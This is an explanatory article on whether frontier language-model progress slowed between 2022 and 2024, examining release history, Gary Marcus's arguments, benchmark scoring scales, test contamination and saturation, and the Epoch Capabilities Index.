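# Did frontier AI progress slow between 2022 and 2024?

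## The models of 2022 to 2024 and the claim that progress slowed

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers use these models to build programs that answer questions, write essays and produce working code. Most people first encountered the technology through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025). In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Many users felt that nothing in the next year or two matched that improvement, and some critics concluded that each year was bringing less progress than the one before.

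### How developers build and test a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a document, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. In its announcement of GPT-4, OpenAI described the documents as a web-scale collection that includes both right and wrong solutions to math problems and both strong and weak reasoning. After pretraining alone, a model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. For example, it may well follow a question with another question.

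Post-training is the later training that shapes a pretrained model. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) hired people to write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. People also ranked several answers to the same message. A second model learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then pushed the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted rank. In 2023 OpenAI thought that GPT-4's abilities came mainly from pretraining, and that this kind of post-training did not improve its exam marks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review, has since described post-training as a growing focus of efforts to improve models. One result of this shift is the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought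 before it answers.

Both stages use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. Answering questions takes inference compute, and reasoning models need a lot of it because they write so much before they answer. More training compute has tended to improve models in a regular way. Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, traces this observation to researchers at the Chinese firm Baidu in 2017 and the name "scaling laws" to OpenAI in 2020. The regular improvement is in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. OpenAI correctly forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that had used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, but wrote in the same announcement that some abilities remained hard to predict. Loss can therefore fall as predicted while the model's usefulness grows faster, grows more slowly or stays level.

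Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely cited benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

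The debate over whether progress slowed concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world at release, even if later models surpass them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, ranks models on its own scale. According to its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page, that model ranked first of 60 at its release in June 2024 and is now tied for 164th of 248.

### From ChatGPT to o3

OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT, a member of its GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022. VentureBeat (2022) reported that text-davinci-003, a related model for programmers, came out in the same week as ChatGPT. The chatbot therefore astonished the public at the end of 2022 partly because it offered a new way to use a model that was already some months old.

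OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, played the model down that day, writing that it seemed "more impressive on first use" than after more time with it (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI also acknowledged that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation, though it appeared once a task was complex enough. People's sense of the improvement must have depended a good deal on what they asked.

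The next releases changed price and convenience at least as visibly as ability. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo at a developers' conference that Microsoft dates to 6 November 2023. OpenAI described the model as more capable than GPT-4, at a third of the price for input and half the price for output. It could take in the equivalent of more than 300 pages at once. On 6 December, Google announced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes. According to *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), Google put the middle size, Pro, into its chatbot that day but held back the largest, Ultra, for safety checks until early the next year.

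In March 2024 the American company Anthropic released Claude 3 in three sizes. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* presents the largest, Opus, as the company's most intelligent model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought it a very big deal, noting in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's benchmark scores in the year since GPT-4's release. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed on 13 May. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, but was faster, half the price and much better with sound and images. Willison (2024), in *Hello GPT-4o*, saw no huge leap in "intelligence" over GPT-4. On 20 June Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and reported that it beat Opus on a wide range of tests at a fifth of the price.

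On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a new kind of model with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models available to the public, and restarted its numbering at 1 to mark the change (OpenAI, 2024). It said GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, also warned against seeing the new models as simply the next step up from GPT-4o, because their better reasoning came with trade-offs in cost and performance. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*) and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). At that point only selected safety testers outside the company could use o3, and VentureBeat reported that its release was planned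 for shortly after the end of January 2025.

Video generation progressed from research systems such as Emu Video, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024) lists among the advances of 2023, to OpenAI's Sora. OpenAI previewed Sora early in 2024 and, according to its *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024), released it that December.

### Three claims under one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, argued in April 2024 that progress had slowed. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he granted that GPT-3 was vastly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 vastly better than GPT-3. But in the thirteen months since GPT-4's release, he saw modest improvements, with several rivals level with GPT-4 and none decisively ahead. In May, he wrote in *GPT-4o hot take* that GPT-4o was not a lot different from GPT-4 Turbo, which was itself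 not hugely different from GPT-4. In November, as the press reported disappointment inside the laboratories, he declared the matter settled in *CONFIRMED*. He maintained this view in a 2025 interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic denied that progress had slowed, though both had an obvious interest in doing so. NDTV's *After A Meteoric Rise, Artificial Intelligence Progress Now Slowing Down?* (2024), a news agency story, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying "There is no wall" and reports the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the rate of improvement pointed to human-level AI by 2026 or 2027.

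People on both sides tended to slide between three claims:

1. The gain from 2022 to 2023 was the largest of any year.
2. Gains kept shrinking afterwards, each year's smaller than the last.
3. Progress was near its end, because the method was approaching a limit.

The first claim is about a single year, the second about a trend and the third about the future. Either of the first two can be true without the other, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an ideal measure of ability rose by 10 from 2022 to 2023 and by 6, 8 and 9 in the next three years. The first claim would be true, because 2022 to 2023 had the largest gain, but the second would be false, because gains did not keep shrinking. If the measure had instead risen by 12 from 2021 to 2022 and then by 10, 8 and 6, the second claim would be true and the first false.

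Shrinking gains also do not imply that progress will end. Yearly gains of 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 (10 divided by the number of the year) keep getting smaller, yet their sum eventually passes any level. If each gain is instead half the one before (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25), the sum never reaches 20. Both series start with 10 and 5, so the first two yearly gains are not enough to distinguish a slow climb from a ceiling. The third claim could also hold without the other two. Marcus suggested to Booth that developers might simply be short of fresh data, and such a shortage could stop a model series that had been improving by equal steps until then.

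The rate of progress could also dip even if all three claims are false in the long run. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that a temporary lull does not necessarily mean a wider slowdown. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubted that a few months were long enough to judge by, since a plateau could be followed by extremely rapid gains.

"Diminishing returns", the phrase Marcus preferred, is also ambiguous. It can mean less improvement per year, which is the question here, or less improvement per unit of computing power. In November 2024 he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen to the effect that developers were adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvement, which is a complaint about the second. But if every tenfold increase in computing power raised ability by the same amount, the return on each extra chip would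 fall steeply, while a developer who multiplied computing power by ten every year would still improve at a constant yearly rate.

### Which models to compare

Testing the claim also requires choosing which models to compare. One option is the best publicly released model at the end of each calendar year, which is roughly GPT-3.5 for 2022, GPT-4 Turbo for 2023 and o1 for 2024. This matches how people talk about years, but it makes the comparison sensitive to release timing around the end of December. Google had announced Gemini Ultra but not released it when 2023 ended, and OpenAI had done the same with o3 when 2024 ended, so counting announced models would change the measured gain for both 2023 and 2024. Release dates can also lag well behind the work itself (OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4 before its launch). And "best" depends on the task, as OpenAI's remark about o1-preview and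 GPT-4o shows.

Another way is to pick a date and compare the best models twelve months apart. This avoids the December problem, but because large releases are rare, the result can depend heavily on the starting date. A year starting on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release, runs from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. Starting one day later makes GPT-4 the first model, which leaves out the whole jump from GPT-3.5. Marcus's thirteen months began at that point, just after the largest step, and ended five months before the first reasoning models. That doesn't make his observation wrong, but any window placed there would look flat by comparison. A fairer use of this method would try many starting dates and check whether the answer changes.

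The third way compares successive generations, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, without at first accounting for the time between them. Sevilla's argument to Booth relies on this comparison. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used, by his figure, about 100 times as much training compute. Another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster had in November 2024. At the earlier pace, the next such generation would have been due around December 2025. By this measure, 2024 fell in the middle of a generation, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o should not be judged against the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This method is weak because companies choose the names. Since OpenAI restarted its numbering at o1, version numbers no longer track compute, if they ever did. Comparing generations is also little help in measuring yearly progress unless one divides each gain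 by the time it took.

### Equal steps on unequal scales

There remains the scale. Take a benchmark on which three successive models, a year apart, score 50, 80 and 94.1 percent (the scores are invented). Whether the second year's gain is smaller than the first depends on how one counts it:

| Way of counting the gain | First year (50 to 80) | Second year (80 to 94.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 30 | 14.1 |
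| Score multiplied by | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| Errors divided by | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Log-odds added | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The second year's gain is about half the first year's in percentage points, but it removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The two gains are equal in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or ln(p / (1 − p)), because the odds of a right answer quadrupled each year, from 1 (50 percent) to 4 (80 percent) and then to 16 (about 94 percent). A one-point difference near 0 or 100 percent is larger in log-odds than a one-point difference near 50 percent.

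At the bottom of the range, measuring in percentage points distorts progress in the opposite direction. A rise from 1 to 5 to 25 percent looks like a small gain followed by a large one, but the score grows fivefold each time, and the two gains are similar in log-odds (1.65 and 1.85). So even when models improve steadily, progress measured in points tends to appear to accelerate on a new, hard benchmark and slow on an old, easy one.

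Log-odds can also mislead. They assume that a perfect model would score 100 percent, but benchmarks contain faulty questions. Marcus recognized this problem in his own MMLU chart and guessed that the practical maximum might be 95 percent. With that ceiling, the log-odds gains for the invented scores above are no longer equal, at 1.57 in the first year and 3.00 in the second. Guessing similarly distorts low scores, since a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

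Some quantities, such as the length of a task, have no ceiling. For these, a ratio is often the natural measure, and researchers speak of a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. But it matters which quantity is doubling. Marcus wrote his April 2024 essay partly in reply to the business scholar Ethan Mollick, who had claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick cited had instead measured how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling.

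## Scores on single tests, year by year

Developers nearly always publish benchmark scores when they release a frontier model, so one way to check the slowdown claim is to compare the best scores at the end of each year. Six tests cover the period reasonably well, though only three existed in 2022: MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects; MATH, a set of about 12,000 middle- and high-school mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a test of writing short functions in the programming language Python.

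The newer tests are much harder. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), from November 2023, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in a question's field answer 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from other fields get 34 percent, even with unrestricted web access and over half an hour per question. Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the two expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. SWE-bench, also from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. FrontierMath, launched by Epoch AI in November 2024, has original mathematics problems. A typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

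Many of the scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also lists the best earlier results from other developers, and from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of testing code and scores. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2022 mathematics results of Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific text. Stanford HAI gives the top MATH scores achieved by any method in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists GPQA scores for OpenAI's older models.

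The table shows each year's best score in percent, or one within a point or two of it. It includes research systems but leaves out the unreleased Gemini Ultra (2023) and o3 (2024). An asterisk marks a score measured after the year ended.

| Test | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Sources, in order of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.2 (Flan-PaLM, Google) | 86.4 (GPT-4) | 91.8 (o1) | OpenAI's GPT-4 report for both; OpenAI's simple-evals |
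| MATH, any method | 65 (model not named) | 84 (a system based on GPT-4) | 96.4 (o1) | Stanford HAI for both; OpenAI's simple-evals |
| MATH, one answer per problem | 33.6 (Minerva) | 64.3* (GPT-4 Turbo) | 96.4 (o1) | Lewkowycz and colleagues; OpenAI's simple-evals for both |
| HumanEval | 65.8 (CodeT with GPT-3.5) | 83.7* (GPT-4 Turbo) | 92.4 (o1-preview) | OpenAI's GPT-4 report; OpenAI's simple-evals for both |
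| GPQA Diamond | 28.1* (GPT-3.5) | 42.5* (GPT-4 Turbo) | 75.7 (o1) | Anthropic; OpenAI's simple-evals for both |
| SWE-bench | no test yet | about 2 (Claude 2) | about 49 (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | the test's creators; Anthropic |
| FrontierMath | no test yet | no test yet | under 2 (several models) | Epoch AI |

In percentage points, the gain roughly halved on MMLU (from 11.2 to 5.4) and HumanEval (from 17.9 to 8.7), but more than doubled on GPQA (from 14.4 to 33.2). In log-odds, the gain on HumanEval fell only from 0.98 to 0.86.

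Whether progress on MATH slowed depends on which results are compared. The best result by any method rose by 19 points and then by 12, but the best result with a single answer per problem rose by 31 and then by 32. The two differ because the record-holders of 2022 and 2023 needed extra help that o1 did not. Minerva, for example, reached 50.3 percent when researchers had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer.

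SWE-bench shows the largest jump, but its two scores are not strictly comparable. The 2024 score is for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up and somewhat easier selection of the problems, and by then developers were also giving models better tools for searching and editing code. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of about 25 percent for o3 on FrontierMath, so the yearly gain on that test depends heavily on whether o3 is counted in 2024 or 2025.

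### Three models on two tests

People who say that progress slowed often have in mind the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o1. These models scored 70.0, 86.4 and 91.8 percent on MMLU, and 28.1, 35.7 and 75.7 percent on GPQA Diamond. The o1 figure for MMLU is slightly uncertain because OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives 92.3 for o1-preview and 90.8 for o1, while simple-evals gives 90.8 for o1-preview and 91.8 for o1. Someone may have swapped the two models in the earlier table.

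| Gain | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| MMLU, errors divided by | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, log-odds | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| GPQA Diamond, percentage points | 7.6 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, errors divided by | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, log-odds | 0.35 | 1.72 |

The gain on MMLU therefore shrank whether measured in percentage points or log-odds, though the contrast is milder in log-odds. GPT-4 cut the error rate from 30.0 to 13.6 percent, and o1 then cut it to 8.2 percent. If anything, the testing conditions favoured o1, which reasoned in writing before it answered. Reasoning in writing also raised Claude 3 Opus's MMLU score from 86.8 to 88.2 percent in Anthropic's tests.

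The contrast can disappear if the highest achievable score is below 100 percent. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain an error. If a perfect model would therefore score only 93.5 percent, the natural measure of progress is ln(p / (0.935 − p)), and the two gains become 1.41 and 1.49. With a ceiling of 95 percent, they are 1.28 and 1.05. The true ceiling can't be much below 93.5 percent, since o3 later scored 93.3 at its highest effort setting, but it could well be higher, because a model sometimes matches a wrong answer key. Whether progress on MMLU slowed thus depends on a difference of a point or two in the ceiling, which nobody has measured precisely.

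GPQA has the opposite problem. A model that guesses gets about 50 of the 198 Diamond questions right, give or take 6, and GPT-3.5 got about 56. The test could barely distinguish GPT-3.5 from a model that knew nothing, so whatever improvement went into GPT-3.5, and much of what went into GPT-4, hardly affected the scores. If we correct for guessing by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, the log-odds gains are 1.35 and 2.53. But if GPT-3.5's true success rate was 26 percent rather than 28.1, a difference that luck could easily explain, the first gain rises to 2.51 and the two are nearly equal.

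A question separates two models only if one of them is clearly more likely to answer it correctly. GPT-3.5 answered most MMLU questions correctly and GPT-4 answered most of the rest, which left few valid questions on which o1 could do better. GPQA had many questions on which o1 could do better than GPT-4, but few that GPT-4 could answer and GPT-3.5 could not. MMLU is therefore better for measuring the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and GPQA for the improvement from GPT-4 to o1. Comparing the sizes of the two improvements would require tests linked on a common scale, which combined indices try to provide.

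### Marcus's evidence of April 2024

Gary Marcus ran into the same difficulty when he argued that returns were diminishing. OpenAI had just published a chart of scores for its new version of GPT-4 Turbo, and Marcus objected that it showed only recent models. He wanted a longer history, but for many tests he found no scores for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and sometimes none for GPT-4. He plotted MMLU, which had scores for all three. They rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly at all from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

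He knew that a ceiling might explain the flattening, but his gut sense was that models had not yet reached MMLU's real one. He also plotted results for Connections, a *New York Times* game in which the player sorts sixteen words into four groups. He put a bright human's score at 90 percent or more, and the models scored far below that, so a ceiling could not explain a slowdown on this test. Using data from Lech Mazur, who tests models on the game, he again found a large gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and only a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

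*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. The top models are statistically indistinguishable in both cases, but in stagnation they are still far from the ceiling, and a new kind of model may cause scores to rise again. The distinction fits Marcus's two plots, since MMLU was approaching saturation in April 2024 and Connections, on his evidence, had stagnated.

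In September 2024, o1-preview scored 87 percent on a set of 436 Connections puzzles, up from 26.5 percent for GPT-4o, the previous best single model. Marcus was right to look for a slowdown on a test with plenty of room for improvement, but five months later the results showed the opposite. He was also right that MMLU scores still had some room to rise, since o1 scored about five points higher than GPT-4 Turbo had in April. That gain is small enough that his MMLU curve would still look flat with o1 added.

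According to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, Andrew White, a chemist at the research nonprofit FutureHouse, described surprise and disappointment at how little chatbots had improved for scientific tasks in the year and a half after GPT-4. He credited the o1 series with changing that.

But other scores available in April 2024 looked less flat than the ones Marcus plotted. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had reached 50.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 35.7 for GPT-4. Between the November 2023 and April 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU rose by only 2 points, while GPQA rose by 7 and MATH by 9. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4 percent on GPQA, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*. That was a gain of nearly 24 points over GPT-4 in fifteen months, before any reasoning model existed.

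Marcus wanted a long history of scores, which is enough to explain why he chose MMLU, since any test with scores going back to GPT-2 must be old.

### Faulty questions, leaks and extra attempts

Some tests have a far larger share of flawed problems than MMLU. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. As on MMLU, such errors usually make late progress on a test look smaller than it was.

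Leaked test questions can have the opposite effect, making progress look faster than it was. If the questions appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and later models have had more time to pick up a published test. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in GPT-4's training data and left that test out of its results. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. This risk particularly affects the GPQA comparison, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out before the test and o1 came out after it.

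Checks for memorized answers have been mostly reassuring. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 MATH problems that Minerva had solved with especially high agreement among its answers, searched for them in the web pages in its training data and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems the model had solved, and its accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals. For GPQA Diamond, *VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 questions into 871 variants and gave both sets to sixteen models, which averaged 79.3 percent on the originals and 79.4 percent on the variants. Models that had mainly memorized answers would be expected to do worse on the variants. However, the result is limited evidence against memorization because language models, rather than a program, validated the new answers, and *VeRA* itself declines to use it as a check on familiarity. The sixteen models also did not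 include o1.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than the choice of model. The middle-sized version of Minerva solved 27.6 percent of MATH problems with one answer each, and 43.4 percent when its most common answer out of 256 was scored. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 84.5 percent of the problems, although Lewkowycz and colleagues thought that some of those correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. Comparing one model's single-answer score with another's score for getting at least one of 256 answers right could therefore suggest a threefold difference in ability between two equally capable models.

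Other published scores also vary, by smaller amounts, with how the test was run. Claude 3 Opus went from 50.4 to 59.5 percent on GPQA Diamond when Anthropic changed the prompt and took a vote over 32 answers. Anthropic's report of those scores lists GPT-4 at both 42.5 and 52.9 percent on MATH, depending on the prompt and on who ran the test. Gemini Ultra scored above the human baseline of about 90 percent on MMLU, but with the standard five-example prompt it scored 83.7 percent, lower than GPT-4. On tasks that take many steps, scores also depend on how many steps the model is allowed. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, with a limit of 15 steps, and 22 percent with a limit of 50.

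Reasoning models further complicate year-by-year comparisons because they use much more inference compute per answer. On AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 problems with one answer each, and GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum inference-compute setting. The improvement is real for anyone willing to pay for the extra compute, but it didn't come at constant cost.

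Scores do not always rise from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI reported that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 46.0 percent on GPQA, down from 53.1 percent for the August version, and 68.5 percent on MATH, down from 75.9 percent. Someone who used only GPT-4o that autumn, and not o1, could reasonably have concluded that models were getting worse at science.

The choice of tests introduces a bias that careful measurement cannot remove. Researchers build new tests where current models fail, since a test that every model passes is of little use. Scores on a new test therefore start low and have much more room to rise than to fall. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it had deliberately looked for well-known tests from each period on which the earlier model struggled, a choice it acknowledged was subjective. Its result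 is evidence against a standstill, because GPT-5 could do many things GPT-4 could not, but it is little help in judging which advance was larger. This method biases the answer towards steady progress, while Marcus's demand for tests with a long history biases it towards a slowdown.

### The same tests in late 2026

Most of the tests in the table can no longer measure progress at the frontier. By September 2024, OpenAI regarded MATH as unable to differentiate the best models. On HumanEval, o4-mini reached 99 percent in 2025. GPQA lasted longer, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called it clearly saturated. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the test on new releases. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3 percent, for GPT-6 Astra.

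Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 showed saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it is 1 when the top five models are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a test with 10,000 questions, if the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best 93 percent, R is about 0.6 and the index is 0.70, which counts as high. The formula treats this test as if it had only 100 questions, the square root of the true number, so that very large tests do not dominate. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

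Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also close to the maximum. The website Live in the Future lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6 percent on Verified and 64.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant. A developer's progress in 2026 would look slow on Verified even if it looked fast on Pro, because Verified leaves less room for improvement.

Models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath to solving nearly all of it in under two years. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that at least one model had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. Epoch AI guessed that the models of the time would not get past 70 percent even with unlimited attempts. Errors in the test may explain part of that limit. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main set, and the other 57 percent needed no correction.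 This matches the share that models had solved, but the match could be a coincidence, since an error in a problem doesn't necessarily change its answer.

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had the best FrontierMath score so far, 50 percent, and that the FrontierMath team expected saturation within a year or two. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The June corrections probably explain some of that rise, but they cannot explain most of the increase since November 2024, when the best score was under 2 percent.

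For its next test, Epoch AI switched from problems with known answers to unsolved ones. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* page dates to 1 September 2026, consists of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. A model scores only by proving or disproving one of the open statements.

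## Indices that combine many tests

MMLU measures the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 well, and GPQA does the same for the improvement from GPT-4 to o1, but neither covers both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts all three models on one scale by combining 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as independent.

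Ho and colleagues start from the problem that a test can compare two models only when neither scores near the bottom or the top. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. The index combines many short-lived tests into a single scale that covers a longer period.

### How the index works

Item response theory, the statistical method behind the index, comes from education, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

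expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50 percent. If p is the expected score, the same formula can be written as ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D). Equal gains in capability therefore produce equal gains in log-odds on any one test, but the number of ECI points that corresponds to a given gain in log-odds depends on the test's slope, α. A rise of 1 in log-odds corresponds to 10 points on a test with a slope of 0.1 and 5 points on a test with a slope of 0.2.

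Epoch AI illustrates this with two tests that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 35 index points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI. A test with a steeper slope separates similar models better but saturates sooner, so it is useful over a narrower range of capability.

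Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.14, so that moving from 50 to 80 percent on either is worth about 10 points. An old model scores 50 percent on A, a middle model scores 80 percent on A and 20 percent on B, and a new model scores 80 percent on B. The middle model is then 10 points above the old one, the difficulty of B is 10 points above the middle model, and the new model is 10 points above the difficulty of B. The new model is therefore about 30 points ahead of the old one.

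In practice the slopes are also unknown and have to be estimated from models that were run on more than one test. If two models differ by 2 in log-odds on one test and by 1 on another, the first test must be twice as steep, because the distance between the models is the same in both cases. The estimates improve as more models are run on both tests.

Benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving every slope, would not change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, a leading model of August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because these two values are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

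Until autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). In November 2026 it changed to a Bayesian method, which starts from broad assumptions about all the unknowns and uses the scores to narrow them down. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. To enter the index, a model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

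Neither version uses release dates or training compute, and nothing in the fit favours steady progress. Any slowdown or acceleration in the index must therefore come from the test scores or from how the formula combines them.

### The years compared

In December 2025 Epoch AI published scores that extended the index back to the end of 2021. Four of them cover the disputed period:

| Model | Date in Epoch AI's data | ECI | Interval |
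|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |

The best models at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024 were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1, respectively. The top score rose by 7.2 points in 2023 and 16.5 in 2024. The best 2021 model in the same data, a Google research system called GLaM, scored 109.0, so the gain in 2022 was about 9.6. On these figures, the gain was smallest in 2023, even though GPT-4 came out that year.

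The yearly gains look different if each year starts in mid-March. The best score rose by 7.2 points from 15 March 2022 to 15 March 2023, by 0.8 in the next twelve months, and by 15.7 in the twelve after that. In April 2024, just after that second year ended, Gary Marcus wrote that progress had slowed. The index supports him on that period, but he was wrong to treat the slowdown as a sign of what would follow.

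The wide intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 considerably weaken the comparison between calendar years. GPT-4's score affects both gains. If its true value was higher than 125.8, the gain in 2023 was larger and the gain in 2024 smaller by the same amount. The two gains would be equal at about 130.5, which is inside GPT-4's interval. If we read the intervals as 90 percent ranges with independent and roughly normal errors, the gain could have been anywhere from −6 to 20 points in 2023 and from 7 to 26 in 2024, and the probability that 2024 had the larger gain is about three in four. The errors for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are probably not independent, since the two models took many of the same old tests. If those errors moved together, the probability would be somewhat higher.

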